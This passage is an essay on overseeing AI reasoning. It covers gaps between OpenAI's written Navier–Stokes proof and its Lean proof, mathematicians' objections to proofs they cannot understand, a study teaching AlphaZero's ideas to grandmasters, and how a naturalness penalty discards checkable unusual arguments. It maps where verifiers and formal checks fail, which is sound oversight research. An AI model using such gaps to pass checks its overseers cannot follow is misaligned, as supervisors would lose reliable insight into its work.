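A Lean proof supports only what someone has written in Lean. OpenAI released a Lean proof alongside its written solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Bastounis and colleagues compared the two and found that they differ.

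In one place, the written proof bounds the derivatives of one function by using up to four more derivatives of another. The closest Lean theorem needs five more, so it is a weaker result. In another place, both the bound and the argument for it differ. Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the written proof is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem. OpenAI replied that its models may have come up with two distinct proofs, Hindustan Times reports.

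The mismatch doesn't matter for checking only whether the theorem is true, but a mathematician who wants to use the four-derivative bound in other work can't rely on the Lean proof for it. Readers may therefore trust a readable argument too much because it comes with a formal proof, as they may with a translation that hides the solver's reasoning.

Formal checking also requires a question stated in formal terms. A mathematical conjecture can often be written in a few lines of Lean, which experts can compare with the original. Supervisors of AI systems more often need to know whether a treatment plan suits a patient, whether a summary leaves out something important, or whether a program does what its users want. A proof can show that the program meets a written specification, but not that the specification captures what the users want.

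Formal checking faces a theoretical obstacle even within mathematics. Bastounis and colleagues argue that translating mathematical prose faithfully requires resolving its ambiguities, and that this is harder in general than the halting problem, the standard example of a problem no program can solve. This worst-case result doesn't prevent a careful translation of a particular text, and a short conjecture may contain no serious ambiguity. But questions about people's interests or intentions are usually much less precise than mathematical prose, so formal checking is unlikely to cover more than a small part of oversight.

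People still check the proofs in some of the most prominent cases. OpenAI has a 1,147-page proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underpins physicists' account of the universe, rests on firm mathematics. Hindustan Times reports that a committee of five physicists is holding it back until they are convinced it is correct.

### Accepting a proof without understanding it

Some mathematicians object that they wanted understanding rather than a verdict. In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics, signed a declaration that Tao (2026) published as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can now solve major open problems, but they regard solving problems as a proxy for understanding. They say a new proof normally becomes common knowledge through years of talks, discussions and simplifications that may end in a textbook, and they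 warn that producing true-or-false verdicts quickly could damage that process.

The computer scientist Russell Impagliazzo makes a similar point in The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), an interview about AI's refutation of a hypothesis he helped propose. He thinks that when people solve a problem, they also share the thinking behind the solution, which is often more valuable than the solution itself. He would have preferred the refutation to come from a person who could explain it.

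In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen discusses an OpenAI model's full proof of a theorem that he had proved in a weaker form in 2016. He presumes the new proof is correct because he understands that a Lean version exists, but he expects to need time to digest it. He recognizes that it starts where his own paper stopped and then uses techniques that specialists in neighboring fields probably know. He found the document that OpenAI supplied to show the model's reasoning interesting but opaque.

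Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, thinks the medalists' objections will seem weaker over time. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), he agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argues that what counts as understanding has always changed. Mathematicians already accept the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof fills thousands of pages and can't be fully absorbed by any one person. He expects that interpreting an AI system's work may likewise take many people.

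A supervisor who only needs to know whether a statement is true can rely on a Lean proof, however strange the argument. But the supervisor may also need to understand the argument, since understanding can help with later questions, including ones that nobody can state formally. In that case, someone has to explain it. A naturalness penalty doesn't supply that explanation, and it may remove the new ideas that people would most need to have explained.

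### Teaching four grandmasters

An argument can sometimes be explained through examples rather than in words the audience already knows. Schut and colleagues tested whether people could learn some of the chess program AlphaZero's unfamiliar ideas from examples. AlphaZero had learned by playing against itself, without human games, so nothing in its training had kept its play similar to that of humans.

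The researchers looked for patterns in AlphaZero's internal activity that led it to choose particular plans. They then applied two filters:

- To find new ideas, they kept patterns with information that appeared in AlphaZero's games but not in human ones.
- To find teachable ideas, they kept patterns that helped another AI system, which had not known the idea, to perform better on a related task.

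The researchers turned the remaining patterns into chess puzzles. In one position, most players would use a rook to continue an attack on the king's side of the board. AlphaZero retreats its queen to regroup its pieces on the other side, the only plan that keeps its advantage.

Four leading grandmasters, including former world champions, tried to find the best moves before and after studying AlphaZero's choices. All four chose AlphaZero's moves more often afterward. Their comments also showed that they understood and appreciated its plans.

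Four people is a very small sample. If studying had no effect and each player was equally likely to do better or worse the second time, there would still be a 1 in 16 chance that all four improved. The study compared the players with their own earlier results, so practice with the puzzles may also have helped.

The choice of ideas and pupils also made success more likely. The second filter removed ideas that another AI system couldn't learn, so the study can't show what share of AlphaZero's knowledge people could acquire. Schut and colleagues chose top grandmasters because they thought the new ideas might lie just beyond what such players knew. A weaker player might have learned nothing from the same puzzles. Chess also makes teaching easier because a strong program can quickly confirm which move is best, whereas on many oversight questions teachers would have no such way to check answers.

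Even so, the experiment weakens the claim that a verifier can't use an argument unless someone can restate it in familiar steps. The grandmasters worked out the new ideas themselves from examples, without a translation into standard chess principles, which the ideas often broke. A learned verifier could in principle improve in the same way, by training on unusual arguments known to be correct.

Teaching can also make later arguments less unusual. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved a central conjecture about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026) quotes an expert who concluded that number theory is more useful for such questions than people had suspected. He expected many number theorists to look at other problems in the same area within months. If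 they succeed and publish, a reference model trained on their papers will assign a higher probability to the next argument of this kind.

### Which arguments are really lost

The real loss from a naturalness penalty is the arguments that the verifier could check, or could learn to check, but that nobody restates before the penalty applies. The number of such arguments depends heavily on when the penalty applies.

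Suppose a prover could find 100 unusual honest arguments. A translator could restate 50 of them, and a program could check another 15 in their original form. A verifier could learn to judge 15 more if it trained on enough examples. No available verifier could judge the remaining 20 in any form.

If the penalty applies only after the translator and the program have finished, and suppresses everything that remains, oversight loses the 15 arguments that the verifier would have had to learn. If it applies while the prover is still searching, and is strong enough to suppress all 100 arguments, oversight loses 80. In both cases, the defender is right about the other 20, at least until a better verifier is available.

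Nobody has measured what proportion of unusual arguments can be restated, taught or formally checked. The famous proofs of 2026 are unrepresentative because experts were eager to explain them and companies were willing to pay for formal versions. An unusual argument about an ordinary business decision will rarely get an expert explanation or a formal version. It may be correct, and a verifier may be able to follow it after some practice, but nobody will look at it if the system discards it automatically.

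The arguments that a verifier could learn to judge are also the easiest to dismiss by mistake. The penalty removes the examples the verifier would need for training, so it does badly when later tested on such arguments. This result seems to confirm that it could never have used them. A researcher who had tested the four grandmasters only before they studied AlphaZero's moves would likewise have wrongly concluded that they couldn't learn from those moves.
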